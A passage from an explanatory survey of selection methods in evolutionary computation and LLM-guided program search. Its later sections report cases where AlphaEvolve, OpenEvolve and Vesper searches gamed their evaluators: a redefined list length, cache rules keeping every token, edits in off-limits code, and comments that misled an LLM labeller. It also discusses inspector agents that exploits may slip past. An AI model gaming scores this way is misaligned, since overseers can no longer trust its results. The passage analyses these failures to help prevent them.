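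Epsilon-lexicase relaxes the selection rule by keeping every program whose error on a test is within a threshold ε of the best. If ε is 1, only D passes every test, so D wins every time. Researchers developed this version for problems with continuous errors, where programs rarely have exactly the same error and the first test would otherwise determine nearly every selection.

With lexicase, the designer still has to choose the threshold, or the rule for calculating it, and the tests. If the designer included ten copies of test 1, A's chance of selection would rise from 33% to 83%. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) adds that performance also depends on the population size and the number of generations, which it calls "hidden" parameters.

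### How lexicase compares with tournaments

Lexicase has done best in program synthesis, the search for a program that turns given inputs into the correct outputs. Researchers commonly measure the success rate, which is the share of runs that end with a program that also passes unseen tests. In *The 2025 ACM GECCO Impact Award*, Helmuth and Spector (2026) look back at a standard set of 29 problems they took from introductory programming textbooks and published in 2015. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* reports that lexicase outperformed tournament selection on problems from this set and its successor. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) cites a 2020 comparison in which lexicase and its variants were consistently at the top, although epsilon-lexicase was not among the best.

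Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2020) tested whether specialists explain this advantage. When they prevented lexicase from selecting specialists, it performed worse and the population became less varied. They also modified tournament selection so that it could select specialists. The modified version did better than ordinary tournament selection but not as well as lexicase, so specialists seem to account for only part of the difference.

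The advantage is less clear in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) compared epsilon-lexicase with tournaments of seven on three artificial problems and four real datasets. Each setting had 30 runs of 2,000 generations, with populations of 500. Some runs used all the training cases. Others used down-sampling, in which each generation uses only some of the cases, here 10%, chosen either at random or with a method that favours varied cases.

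Without down-sampling, tournament selection did significantly worse than lexicase on two of the artificial problems, and its program trees grew up to four times as large. With down-sampling, the two methods had similar errors on unseen data, and tournament selection took about 40% less time. Lexicase can be slow because, in the worst case, the work of choosing parents grows with the square of the population size. Down-sampling often improved the results of both methods, even though those runs did a tenth as many evaluations, but it made results worse on a small problem in which all five inputs mattered.

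The example with A, B and C suggests why down-sampling helps tournament selection. If each generation uses one random test, the total error is the error on that test, so each program comes first in a third of the generations. Lexicase also chooses each program a third of the time, but it reorders the tests for every parent, so it can select all three specialists in the same generation.

Geiger and colleagues used datasets with fewer than 250 cases and limit their conclusion to symbolic regression. They cite evidence from *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* that lexicase performs better in program synthesis even when both methods use down-sampling.

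Lexicase also did well against Pareto methods in *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026). Formulas evolved with lexicase predicted unseen data better than those evolved with NSGA-II's tournaments on 13 datasets and worse on 5. Against a simpler Pareto tournament, lexicase did better on 10 and worse on 2, but the Pareto tournament trained much faster, partly because it favoured simpler formulas. Lexicase was already the standard method in the researchers' system, which may have given it an advantage.

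### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Suppose two gaits both cover 8 metres for 5 units of energy, but one scratches the floor. A weighted sum of distance and energy gives them the same score, neither dominates the other under Pareto selection, and lexicase selection picks between them at random. If digging into the floor adds 10 centimetres to the distance, the scratching gait gets the higher weighted score, dominates the other and beats it under lexicase. Staged tasks, penalties and constraints do not change this unless the designer accounts for floor damage in them.

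Keeping tests separate has the same limitation. GenProg's sorting repair always returned an empty list and passed every test, so lexicase would never have eliminated it.

A selection method written by a language model is also limited to the measurements the evaluator takes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Zhang et al., 2026) replaces only the code that chooses parents, so the new code may combine those measurements better but cannot use any others.

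Lehman thinks it is unrealistic to list every possible harm in a fitness function. He suggests adapting methods that penalise an agent for changing its environment, which could discourage scratches without a specific rule about floors. But a cleaning robot has to change its environment to clean it, so someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable. He also mentions algorithms that aim for a good enough score rather than the highest possible one, since extreme optimisation may cause many side effects. That would reduce the pressure to gain the extra 10 centimetres, but a gait that scratches the floor could still score well enough.

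A person who chooses the parents can reject that gait if they notice the scratches, even if they hadn't thought about floors beforehand. Lehman warns that this kind of breeding becomes monotonous and exhausting, which makes it hard to use for large populations. One remedy is to train a model to predict the person's choices, but its predictions are then another proxy.

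## Selecting without a fixed target

Weighted sums, Pareto selection and lexicase all favour candidates that perform better, which is a mistake if reaching the goal requires first going through candidates that perform worse. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. You have to push your fingers together to get them out. An algorithm that scored attempts by the distance between the fingers would keep selecting stronger pulls.

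Designers can sometimes get around a deceptive objective with staged tasks, but only if they know the intermediate steps. Lehman and Stanley argue that these steps become harder to identify as goals become more ambitious. They propose ignoring the objective during the search and selecting candidates that do something new.

### A maze with misleading dead ends

They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze within a fixed time. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four showed roughly which way the exit lay. A neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. They evolved the networks with NEAT, a form of neuroevolution that starts with small networks and gradually adds units and connections.

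The ordinary fitness function was b − d, where d is the distance from the robot to the exit at the end of the trial and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. In the harder of the two mazes, dead ends lead towards the exit, while the correct route passes through places that score much lower. A population scored on closeness to the exit tends to collect in the dead ends, where almost any small change to a controller lowers its score.

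Novelty search keeps the rest of the evolutionary algorithm and replaces the score:

1. Run each candidate and record a behaviour description, which is a list of numbers that summarises what it did. For the maze, this was the robot's final position.
2. Compare the description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates. The candidate's novelty is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

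   ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

3. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
4. Choose parents by novelty, and produce offspring in the usual way.
5. Check separately whether any candidate has reached the goal, and stop if one has.

Suppose k is 2, and earlier robots ended their trials 7, 8 and 9 metres along a dead-end corridor that stops just short of the exit. A new robot that also ends at 9 metres is 0 and 1 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. Another robot backs out and ends 4 metres behind the corridor's entrance. It is 11 and 12 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 11.5. Selecting for closeness to the exit would favour the first robot instead. The second robot's advantage is temporary, because once two others have ended their trials in the same spot, stopping there has a novelty of zero.

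Lehman and Stanley used the squared distance between final positions. They ran each method 40 times, for up to 250,000 evaluations each, and also tried choosing parents at random.

| Parents chosen by | Easier maze, runs solved | Average evaluations needed | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
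| Chance | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

In the harder maze, selecting for closeness did no better than chance. Novelty search solved it after about 35,000 evaluations on average. Novelty search also produced simpler networks for the easier maze, with about 25 connections compared with 67 under selection for closeness.

Novelty search looks for new behaviours rather than trying every possible network. A huge number of networks would leave the robot in the same corner, and they all count as one behaviour. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already covered, but the archive need not be complete. When the researchers kept only the 250 most recent entries, the algorithm solved the harder maze in all 40 runs.

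They also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, and novelty search produced robots that walked significantly farther than those selected for walking. Early robots all fell over, so a score for distance would favour whichever robot fell farthest. Under novelty search, each way of falling soon stops being new, and eventually a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything different.

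These results show that ignoring the goal can work better than pursuing it, but not how often it does, because the researchers designed the harder maze to be deceptive. They recommend novelty search for deceptive problems in which the designer can easily describe the relevant behaviour and the task itself limits what candidates can do.

### What counts as different

Novelty search requires the designer to define how behaviours differ, instead of what counts as good performance. Lehman and Stanley showed how this can go wrong by removing two of the harder maze's outer walls. Robots could then go into the empty space outside, where a slightly different heading led to a new final position. These positions counted as new behaviour, although the robots weren't learning to get around walls. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the 2 of 100 when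 selecting for closeness to the goal.

In the closed maze, the method was surprisingly tolerant of changes to the description. Recording the robot's position 200 times during the trial, instead of once at the end, produced a description of 400 numbers but did not make the search less effective. The researchers also divided the maze into grids and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. In the worst case, with only 16 squares, the search needed about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times as many as with exact positions.

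Describing each robot by its distance from the exit did much more harm, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Suppose one robot is stuck in a dead end 3 metres from the exit, and another has stopped on the correct route, also 3 metres from the exit. Both get the same description, so if robots often end up in the dead end, the second robot gets no credit for being new. A good description has to distinguish useful intermediate steps from dead ends, so the designer may need some of the knowledge that novelty search was supposed to make unnecessary.

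Rewarding novelty does not protect the search from a faulty simulator either. Lehman and colleagues describe robots in the video game NERO that evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls, because of a little-known bug in the game engine. In a maze with the same bug, a robot that climbed over a wall would probably end up somewhere new, so novelty search would select it.

### The best of each kind

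Novelty search on its own does not select for performance. Quality diversity methods look for many different candidates, each good for its kind. One of the best known is MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviour descriptions into cells and keeps the highest-scoring candidate found for each cell. The basic version picks one of these candidates at random, mutates it, tests the result and works out which cell it belongs in. The new candidate takes that cell if it is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate, so candidates compete for a place only within their own cell.

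Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites in 2015 to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They described each gait by six numbers, the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and scored it by speed. If each fraction has five levels, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A gait that keeps one foot in the air would probably lose to an ordinary gait in direct competition, but MAP-Elites keeps it in a separate cell, and it could be what the robot needs if that leg breaks. After the researchers damaged the real robot, it used the results from the simulated gaits to choose a few physical trials and found a workable gait in under two minutes.

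One cell was for gaits in which no foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed it would stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues explain that the test ignored the first few tenths of a second, so foot contact before the flip did not count. The description did not require the robot to stay upright. The gait was a legitimate solution and might help a robot with damaged feet, but it did not match what the researchers had meant by walking without using the legs.

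Researchers used MAP-Elites to collect robot arm controllers that moved a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Some controllers instead struck the box in a way that forced the fingers apart, so the gripper held it firmly and the arm could carry it.

Cells also limit how far an exploit can spread. If Sims had used MAP-Elites with cells for different heights, the creatures that fell over would have filled the tall cells, but crawlers could have survived in the short ones. This protection depends on which traits define the cells. With cells for different colours, falling creatures could have won every cell, because a creature of any colour can be tall.

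### People as judges

A person can recognise an interesting result without having described it beforehand. Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, relies on this. Users choose the pictures they like, and the site recombines and mutates the mathematical functions behind them to make the next set. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, was breeding from a picture that resembled an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car. According to Lehman and colleagues, this experience gave him the idea for novelty search, because he had found the car without looking for one.

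If Stanley had scored pictures by their resemblance to a car, the alien's face would presumably have had little chance of becoming a parent. *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining novelty search with objectives, describes a 2011 test of this by Stanley and Brian Woolley. They tried to re-evolve pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder, using each picture as an explicit target. The results never reached the sophistication of the originals. This supports the idea that objectives can hinder the search, although the outcome may partly depend on how the algorithm measured resemblance.

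Human attention is the main limit on this kind of selection. At five seconds per candidate, a person would need about 49 hours to judge the roughly 35,000 candidates in an average successful run on the harder maze. Lehman mentions sharing the work among many people, who need not coordinate. This suits a website for making pictures, where one person can prefer cars and another faces without causing a problem. But someone who needs a particular robot controller would have to get the judges to agree on what to look for.

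Another way to save people's attention is to involve them only at the end. In 1999 Peter Bentley and a group of musicians and developers evolved dance music with a fitness function that scored each sample by its resemblance to number-one hits. A musician then chose among the resulting eight-bar samples and combined them into tracks, some of which did well in clubs. The musician could reject bad samples but never heard any sample that the fitness function had eliminated.

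A judge can also see everything that matters about a picture, but a video of a robot may leave out the scratched floor or the one trial in 50 in which the robot falls down the stairs.

### Models as judges

Human judges get tired, so researchers have used trained models to assess what is interesting. The Innovation Engine evolves pictures towards many objectives at once and scores them with deep neural networks. Both people and the networks could recognise many of the pictures. The researchers entered a selection in a student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming and won an award. The exhibition accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%. However, people had chosen which pictures to enter, so the award didn't depend on the networks' scores alone.

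Evolution can also find images that only the network rates highly. Lehman cites work by Anh Nguyen and colleagues in which an evolutionary algorithm produced a wide variety of patterns that a deep network confidently misidentified. The network had learned from ordinary images, so this is a case of extremal Goodhart. A person can easily spot these failures by looking at the winning images, but they are harder to spot when the judge rates text. Dharna and colleagues mention that language models can manipulate labelling systems to make their performance look better.

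In 2023 Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented OMNI, a method that trains agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that they are ready to learn and that a language model judges interesting. They wanted to avoid the problem in the maze without outer walls, where an algorithm can go on finding trivial variations forever. A fixed formula for novelty may treat collecting six pieces of wood as a new task after collecting five, while a language model has been trained on enough human writing to judge that it is hardly different. But its judgement comes from what people have already written, so it could well overlook something worthwhile that nobody has yet found interesting. When Stanley chose the alien's face on Picbreeder, for example, even he did not know why it would be useful.

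### Opponents that set the score

In competitive coevolution, a candidate's score depends on how well it does against other evolving candidates. Nolfi and Floreano's predator and prey robots evolved this way. The opponents can also be tests.

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved tests alongside sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the contents of two positions in a sequence if they are in the wrong order. To sort three numbers, for example, a network can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The aim is to sort every possible input with as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, the best network people had found used 60 comparisons.

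A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort anything, so a network for three numbers needs only eight tests. If the designer leaves out the last comparison in the three-number example, the network passes seven of them and fails only on 1, 1, 0, which it outputs as 1, 0, 1. With 16 numbers there are 65,536 tests, and a flaw can be much harder to find. A network that fails 100 of them has only about a 2% chance of failing at least one of 15 random tests.

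Hillis first scored the networks on random samples of tests. He placed 65,536 networks on a grid, where they mated with near neighbours, and ran the algorithm for up to 5,000 generations. The best network had 65 comparisons. After a few generations, almost all viable networks passed most of the tests, so the scores barely distinguished them. The population also got stuck, because improving a reasonably good network usually meant making it worse first.

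He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 tests, scored by how many the network in the same grid square failed. If many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it had more offspring, and those networks soon lost their advantage. The populations kept changing for tens of thousands of generations, and the best network had 61 comparisons. Each network also needed only a few tests per generation, which saved much computing time.

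This result was impressive, but the network still used one more comparison than the best human design. Evolution also had a head start, since every network began with the same 32 comparisons that open most of the best known designs. Hillis describes the runs with parasites as consistently better but reports only the best network from each method, so it is hard to tell how large the difference usually was. One great advantage of his problem is that anyone can check a finished network on all 65,536 tests.

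### When competition stops producing progress

Winning against current opponents is a proxy for being good at the task. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied how this proxy fails, using games simple enough for an observer to see a player's true quality. Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describe Watson and Pollack's basic game. Each player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Two populations of 25 compete, and each player is scored on its contests with members of the other population. When every player faced 15 opponents, both populations climbed to the maximum.

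When every player faced only one opponent, the populations periodically disengaged. Suppose the players in one population are between 40 and 45, and those in the other are between 50 and 55 except for one 42. A player with 45 can outscore a player with 41 only by meeting the 42. It has a 60% chance of doing so if it faces 15 of the 25 opponents, but a 4% chance if it faces one. If the 42 disappears, every player in the second population beats every player in the first. All the scores within each population are then equal, so selection cannot favor any player over another, a problem researchers call loss of gradient.

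In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations, hosts and parasites, against each other. Each player was a string of 100 bits, and the string with more ones won. Mutation on its own pushed the hosts towards 50 ones and the parasites towards 75. In a typical run, the populations disengaged around generation 250 and drifted back towards these levels, losing most of what they had gained. They did not re-engage until about generation 500, when a large and unlikely mutation closed the gap.

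#### Going round in circles

Competition can also fail even when the scores still differ. In another of the number games, each player has several numbers, and two players are compared only on the number where they are closest. For example, three players might have two numbers each.

| Player | First number | Second number | Sum | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 11 | B |
| B | 6 | 8 | 14 | C |
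| C | 3 | 6 | 9 | A |

A beats B because they are closest on the second number, where A has 9 and B has 8. B also beats C on the second number. But C beats A, because those two are closest on the first number, where C has 3 and A has 2. A population of Bs can therefore give way to As, then to Cs, and then to Bs again. Each newcomer beats the players it replaces, yet the sum falls from 14 for B to 9 for C. Watson and Pollack call the property that allows this cycle "intransitive superiority". Noble reports that in the full game, where each player has ten numbers, it could lower true quality, not just stop it from rising.

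If the contest instead compares two players only on the number where they differ most, specialists do well. A player with 10, 2 and 2 beats one with 6, 5 and 5 because they differ most on the first number, even though the loser has the higher sum. Noble reports that in this version players improved on a few numbers at a time and no true generalists evolved.

Populations can also settle into a mediocre stable state, in which there is little selection pressure on either side to change although both could be far better. Cartlidge and Bullock describe how this can happen when a population divides into groups whose different second-rate strategies form a stable combination. Resource sharing, a common way to keep a population varied, encourages such groups. It divides one point per opponent among all the players that beat that opponent. If ten players beat one opponent, they get a tenth of a point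 each, while the only player to beat another gets a whole point. This protects unusual players and discourages cycling, but it can also preserve a set of specialists where a single good all-rounder would be better.

In these games the researchers could see from the numbers that something had gone wrong. A designer who uses competition because there is no good way to measure performance has only the wins and losses, which look much the same whether the players are improving or repeating old strategies.

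#### Weaker opponents and older ones

Cartlidge and Bullock tried to prevent disengagement by making the parasites less aggressive. Let x be a parasite's number of wins divided by that of the most successful parasite in its generation. Its fitness is

f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where the designer chooses λ between 0.5 and 1. If λ is 1, the parasite with the most wins has the highest fitness. If λ is 0.75, fitness peaks at 1 for a parasite that wins three-quarters as often as the best one, while the best gets only 0.89. Selection then favours parasites that sometimes lose, and these are the ones that show which hosts are better.

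In the researchers' typical runs, this moderate setting kept the populations engaged and brought both to higher levels than the ordinary score did. The formula has to take effect before the populations disengage, because once every parasite wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and they all get the same score. Lower values of λ made the populations more likely to stagnate below the best possible level, so the designer again has to choose a number, and the best value depends on how uneven the contest is.

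To remedy cycling, researchers instead keep old champions as opponents, in a collection called a hall of fame. Suppose the current champion in the closest-number game is A, and the challengers are C, with 3 and 6, and a new player, D, with 7 and 10. Both beat A, so a contest with A alone does not separate them. If B is still available from an earlier generation, they can also play B, which D beats and C does not.

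Another option is to treat each opponent as a separate objective and use Pareto selection. Noble and Richard Watson used this method in 2001 to evolve strategies for Texas Hold'em poker, where success depends heavily on the other players. One of the resulting strategies never bluffed. Noble reports that Pareto selection did better than ordinary competitive coevolution.

In 2026 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues combined several of these ideas in Digital Red Queen. They used Core War, a game from the 1980s in which programs share a computer's memory and compete to crash one another. A language model wrote and revised the programs. In each round, MAP-Elites searched for a program that could beat the champions of earlier rounds. Later champions tended to do better in held-out tests against programs written by people, so their improvement extended to opponents that had not been used in the search.

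## When language models write the variations

In Digital Red Queen, a language model made the changes that random mutation makes in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Google DeepMind had already done this in two systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolves single functions. In 2024 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that it had beaten the best known results on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, can change a whole codebase, and it improved on matrix multiplication methods that had stood for more than 50 years.

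### The loop

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, break the usual loop into five stages:

1. Choose one or more parent programs, favouring high scores.
2. Put the parent's code, a description of the problem and instructions for improving the program into a prompt.
3. Send the prompt to a language model, which replies with an edit to the code.
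4. Run the edited program and score it.
5. Store the program and its score in a database, from which the next parents will come.

A search repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. In OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, a high-scoring program can also influence later ones without being their parent, because each prompt includes three to five other programs from the database. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenEvolve keeps its population varied. OpenEvolve runs several separate populations, called islands, each with a MAP-Elites archive that sorts programs by length and by how unusual their code is. Neighbouring islands occasionally exchange some of their programs.

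To start AlphaEvolve, a user supplies a written problem statement, a simple first program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot edit. The program can either be the answer or search for one. For example, one geometry problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced users got better results by evolving a program that searched for arrangements within a time limit than by asking for an arrangement directly.

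### What an informed edit changes

A random change to a program's text usually stops it running, which is why genetic programming works on trees. Language models have learned from a great deal of working code, and their edits rarely break the program. Poudel and colleagues found that nearly all the correctly formatted edits in their searches produced valid code, and 30% to 40% of those programs passed a small first test of quality.

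A language model can also make several changes in one edit that would be useless separately. Random mutation might need a million generations to produce three particular changes at once, but a model can write all three together if they form a standard technique it has learned. This makes complicated solutions much easier to reach, and complicated exploits too, so a designer can no longer assume that an exploit will be simple, like the deleted code in GenProg's patches.

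Since each edit is more likely to be useful, a search can succeed with fewer of them. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the standard problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Their system, Vesper, replaces the single reply in stage 3 with a coding agent that can run its program, read the error messages and fix mistakes before submitting it. With the same language model and the same budget of 40 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), OpenEvolve produced 1,510 programs and reached a sum of 2.541, while Vesper produced 452 and reached 2.636, slightly above AlphaEvolve's published result. They ran each system only twice, but the gap is large for this problem.

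A language model's knowledge may not take the search far from its starting point. Poudel and colleagues evolved rules for shrinking the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read. Each rule scores the tokens and decides which ones to keep. The interface described 17 measurements that a rule could use, but the first program used only five. In five searches of 500 rounds each, no program that evolved from it used any of the three measurements that later proved most useful. The researchers then wrote a new starting program with those three. It scored about 91.2 before any evolution, and evolution added 0.2. They used a fairly small language model, and a stronger one might have moved the search further from the first program.

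The wording of the prompt also affects the variations a model writes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, noticed that late in one AlphaEvolve run the best programs contained odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". They think the likely cause was a prompt that asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

### How these searches have gamed their scores

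#### A list that redefined its length

Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One participant found that the system had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In many programming languages, an object can define how its own length is calculated. If an evaluator relies on that definition, a candidate can alter the measurement without changing the evaluator.

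A single random edit would be very unlikely to do this. The program has to define the new type, change its length and return an object of that type, and none of these steps raises the score without the others. Bäuerle and colleagues don't say how this participant fixed the problem. An evaluator could prevent it by copying the output into an ordinary list and counting the items itself.

The mathematicians mostly closed loopholes by trial and error. They ran a short experiment, looked at the results, changed the evaluator and tried again. They started runs of several days only once the short ones looked sound. They looked at pictures of the resulting constructions and at the curve of the best score, but few read the programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long. One mathematician said that when the search seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. The study describes gaming as frequent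 but does not count the experiments it affected.

#### A cache that kept everything

In the cache study, each rule was supposed to sort the cached tokens by importance and keep only the top ones, up to a fixed budget. The score was accuracy on a set of long-text tasks after this compression. Two of four searches produced rules that scored 95.6, the same as with no compression. In both searches, an edit had removed the code that cut the sorted list to the budget, so the rule kept every token, and the evaluator did not check how many it kept.

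Poudel and colleagues added that check, repaired the two programs and tested them again with 88% of the cache discarded. The repaired programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 95.7 without compression. A simple existing method scored 69.2, so neither search had found an improvement.

This exploit required no knowledge of the evaluator. Any programmer might leave out a few characters by mistake, and selection preserved the mistake. The list with its own length is harder to explain as a mistake, though it does not show what aim, if any, the model had.

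The same exploit reappeared in a longer search of 1,500 rounds. At round 1,073 the best program was genuine and scored 90.7. By round 1,264 a program that kept the whole cache had replaced it, scoring 95.6. This time the edit was in a part of the file that the starting program marked as off limits, but only with a comment. OpenEvolve applied edits wherever the text matched, and its standard prompt did not include the restriction. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting any edit outside the permitted block and stating the rule in the prompt.

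#### Lucky probes and missing answers

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search scored each of about 2,500 designs by the highest of several weighted error rates. Training the same design twice can give noticeably different results because the starting weights are random, and the researchers think much of the early improvement came from selecting lucky runs.

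Luck can produce a large apparent gain in a search of this size. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and it occurs even if no candidate contains an exploit. If 2,500 designs were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of one point, the best would look about 3.5 points better than average. Averaging nine training runs for each design would cut this gap to about 1.2 points. Kramár and colleagues trained each design several times, which reduced the noise.

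Kramár and colleagues found an actual exploit in a companion search, which used AlphaEvolve to write difficult test prompts for the safeguards. Some prompts crashed the server that was meant to answer them, and the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. The researchers mitigated the problem by counting missing responses as failures. Many test scripts in GenProg's benchmark had a similar fault. Kramár and colleagues say that surprises like this were common, and they compare theirs with one in a 2025 paper by Bogdan Georgiev and colleagues on using AlphaEvolve for mathematics.

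#### Comments that misled a labeller

If a language model is part of the evaluator, a candidate's wording can raise its score. Dharna and colleagues cite ACES, a 2024 system by Julien Pourcel and colleagues in which a language model generates programming puzzles and a labeller sorts them by the skills they require. The generator's comments misled the labeller. Comments don't change what a program does, so they would not have misled an evaluator that only ran the code. Removing them before labelling would prevent this, but function and variable names could still mislead the labeller.

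### Reviewing the evaluator beforehand

AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critic, a language model that looks for loopholes in the experiment before the search begins. Its prompt lists exploits that the development team has seen. Users can also run the first program and the evaluator together in a quick test, which can reveal faults before the search has taken several days and thousands of calls to the model.

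Bäuerle and colleagues, who built the interface, say that the critic was effective at spotting common problems but that gaming remained common despite it. They acknowledge that they have limited evidence that tools like this work, and they did not compare experiments with and without the critic. The critic is also at a disadvantage because it has to predict exploits from the evaluator alone, before there are any candidates.

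Its advice is also limited by the user's idea of the goal, which often changed during the work. One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. The score gave the search too little guidance, so the participant and the team discussed partial credit for slicing most of the edges. The participant warned that a solution for 99% of the edges can look very different from one for all of them. A heavy penalty for missed edges would help, but the search could still settle on a near miss. Some users added a second measurement, such as the best score with no violations, to distinguish near misses from full solutions.

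### Inspecting winners before they become parents

In Vesper, after the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags as exploits cannot become parents, so in principle an exploit cannot take over the population.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper with and without inspection, and with and without a feature that let the agents look up earlier attempts. For each version, the table gives the average number of programs over two runs and the best valid score from either run.

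| Model writing the programs | Inspection | Looks up earlier attempts | Programs | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
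| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | Yes | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

These figures don't support the paper's claim that inspection improved results for the stronger model. Without inspection, the stronger model's searches produced scores above 10 billion, which plainly came from exploits. After the researchers discarded every score above 3, the best remaining results were as good as or better than those with inspection. Inspection also used part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

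The exploits did not ruin these searches, even though Vesper chose 70% of parents from the top fifth of scores. It chose the other 30% from the rest, and the separate islands may have slowed the exploits' spread. The problem may also be too easy to reveal a difference. Three of the four versions with the stronger model got the same score to five decimal places, which suggests they had all reached a limit. On a harder problem, a search that wasted most of its budget on exploits might do worse.

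Rejecting impossible scores takes very little computation, and for this problem the designer can calculate the limit. Circles that do not overlap cannot cover more than the area of the square, so the sum of πr² over all 26 circles is at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when the circles are equal, so it cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. But an exploit that raised a score from 2.60 to 2.64 would pass this filter and look like a new record.

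Ishibashi and colleagues conclude from the large difference between the two models that more capable models generate more exploits. Dharna and colleagues likewise argue that today's large models can "supercharge" old failures. However, the experiment compared only two models, and the inspector was always the weaker one, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report having people check its decisions, so it may have flagged some legitimate programs and missed some exploits.

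The inspector becomes part of the evaluator, as a held-out test does when a designer uses it repeatedly. If it misses 5% of exploits and a search produces 50, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. A program that passes can become a parent, and its descendants may inherit the features that got it past the inspector.

### Conditions that every output must meet

Poudel and colleagues added a hard constraint to the cache evaluator. A rule that keeps individual tokens must return exactly as many as the budget allows, with no duplicates and no positions outside the text. Otherwise, the evaluator marks the output as invalid instead of giving it a low score.

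Unlike an inspector, this kind of check does not depend on judging the code. The fall from 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0 roughly shows how misleading the original scores were, although the first figure comes from slightly milder compression. It does not measure how much the check would reduce gaming in new searches.

The check is looser for rules that keep whole blocks of tokens, including the best rule in the study. The evaluator does not require their token count to match the budget exactly, and the count depends on the code that selects the blocks. A designer who relies on that code must protect it from edits. The designer must also think of the right condition, and in this study that happened only after the searches had exploited its absence.

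### Separate scorers and exact checks

Another defence is to base the final score on tasks the search never sees. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that improve an agent's harness, the code that gives a model its tools and instructions. The model can test its changes on 160 visible tasks. Once it has finished, the benchmark freezes the harness and scores it on 448 hidden tasks. The best harness, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 46.3 on these, compared with 29.7 for the starting version.

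A harness that had stored answers to the visible tasks would gain nothing on the hidden ones, so a gain there is good evidence of real improvement. But both sets come from the same five benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's harness had separate procedures for two of them, which will help on the hidden tasks but perhaps not on other office work. The same language model also grades the open-ended tasks in both sets, so a style of answer that earned undeserved marks during the search would probably earn them again in the final test.

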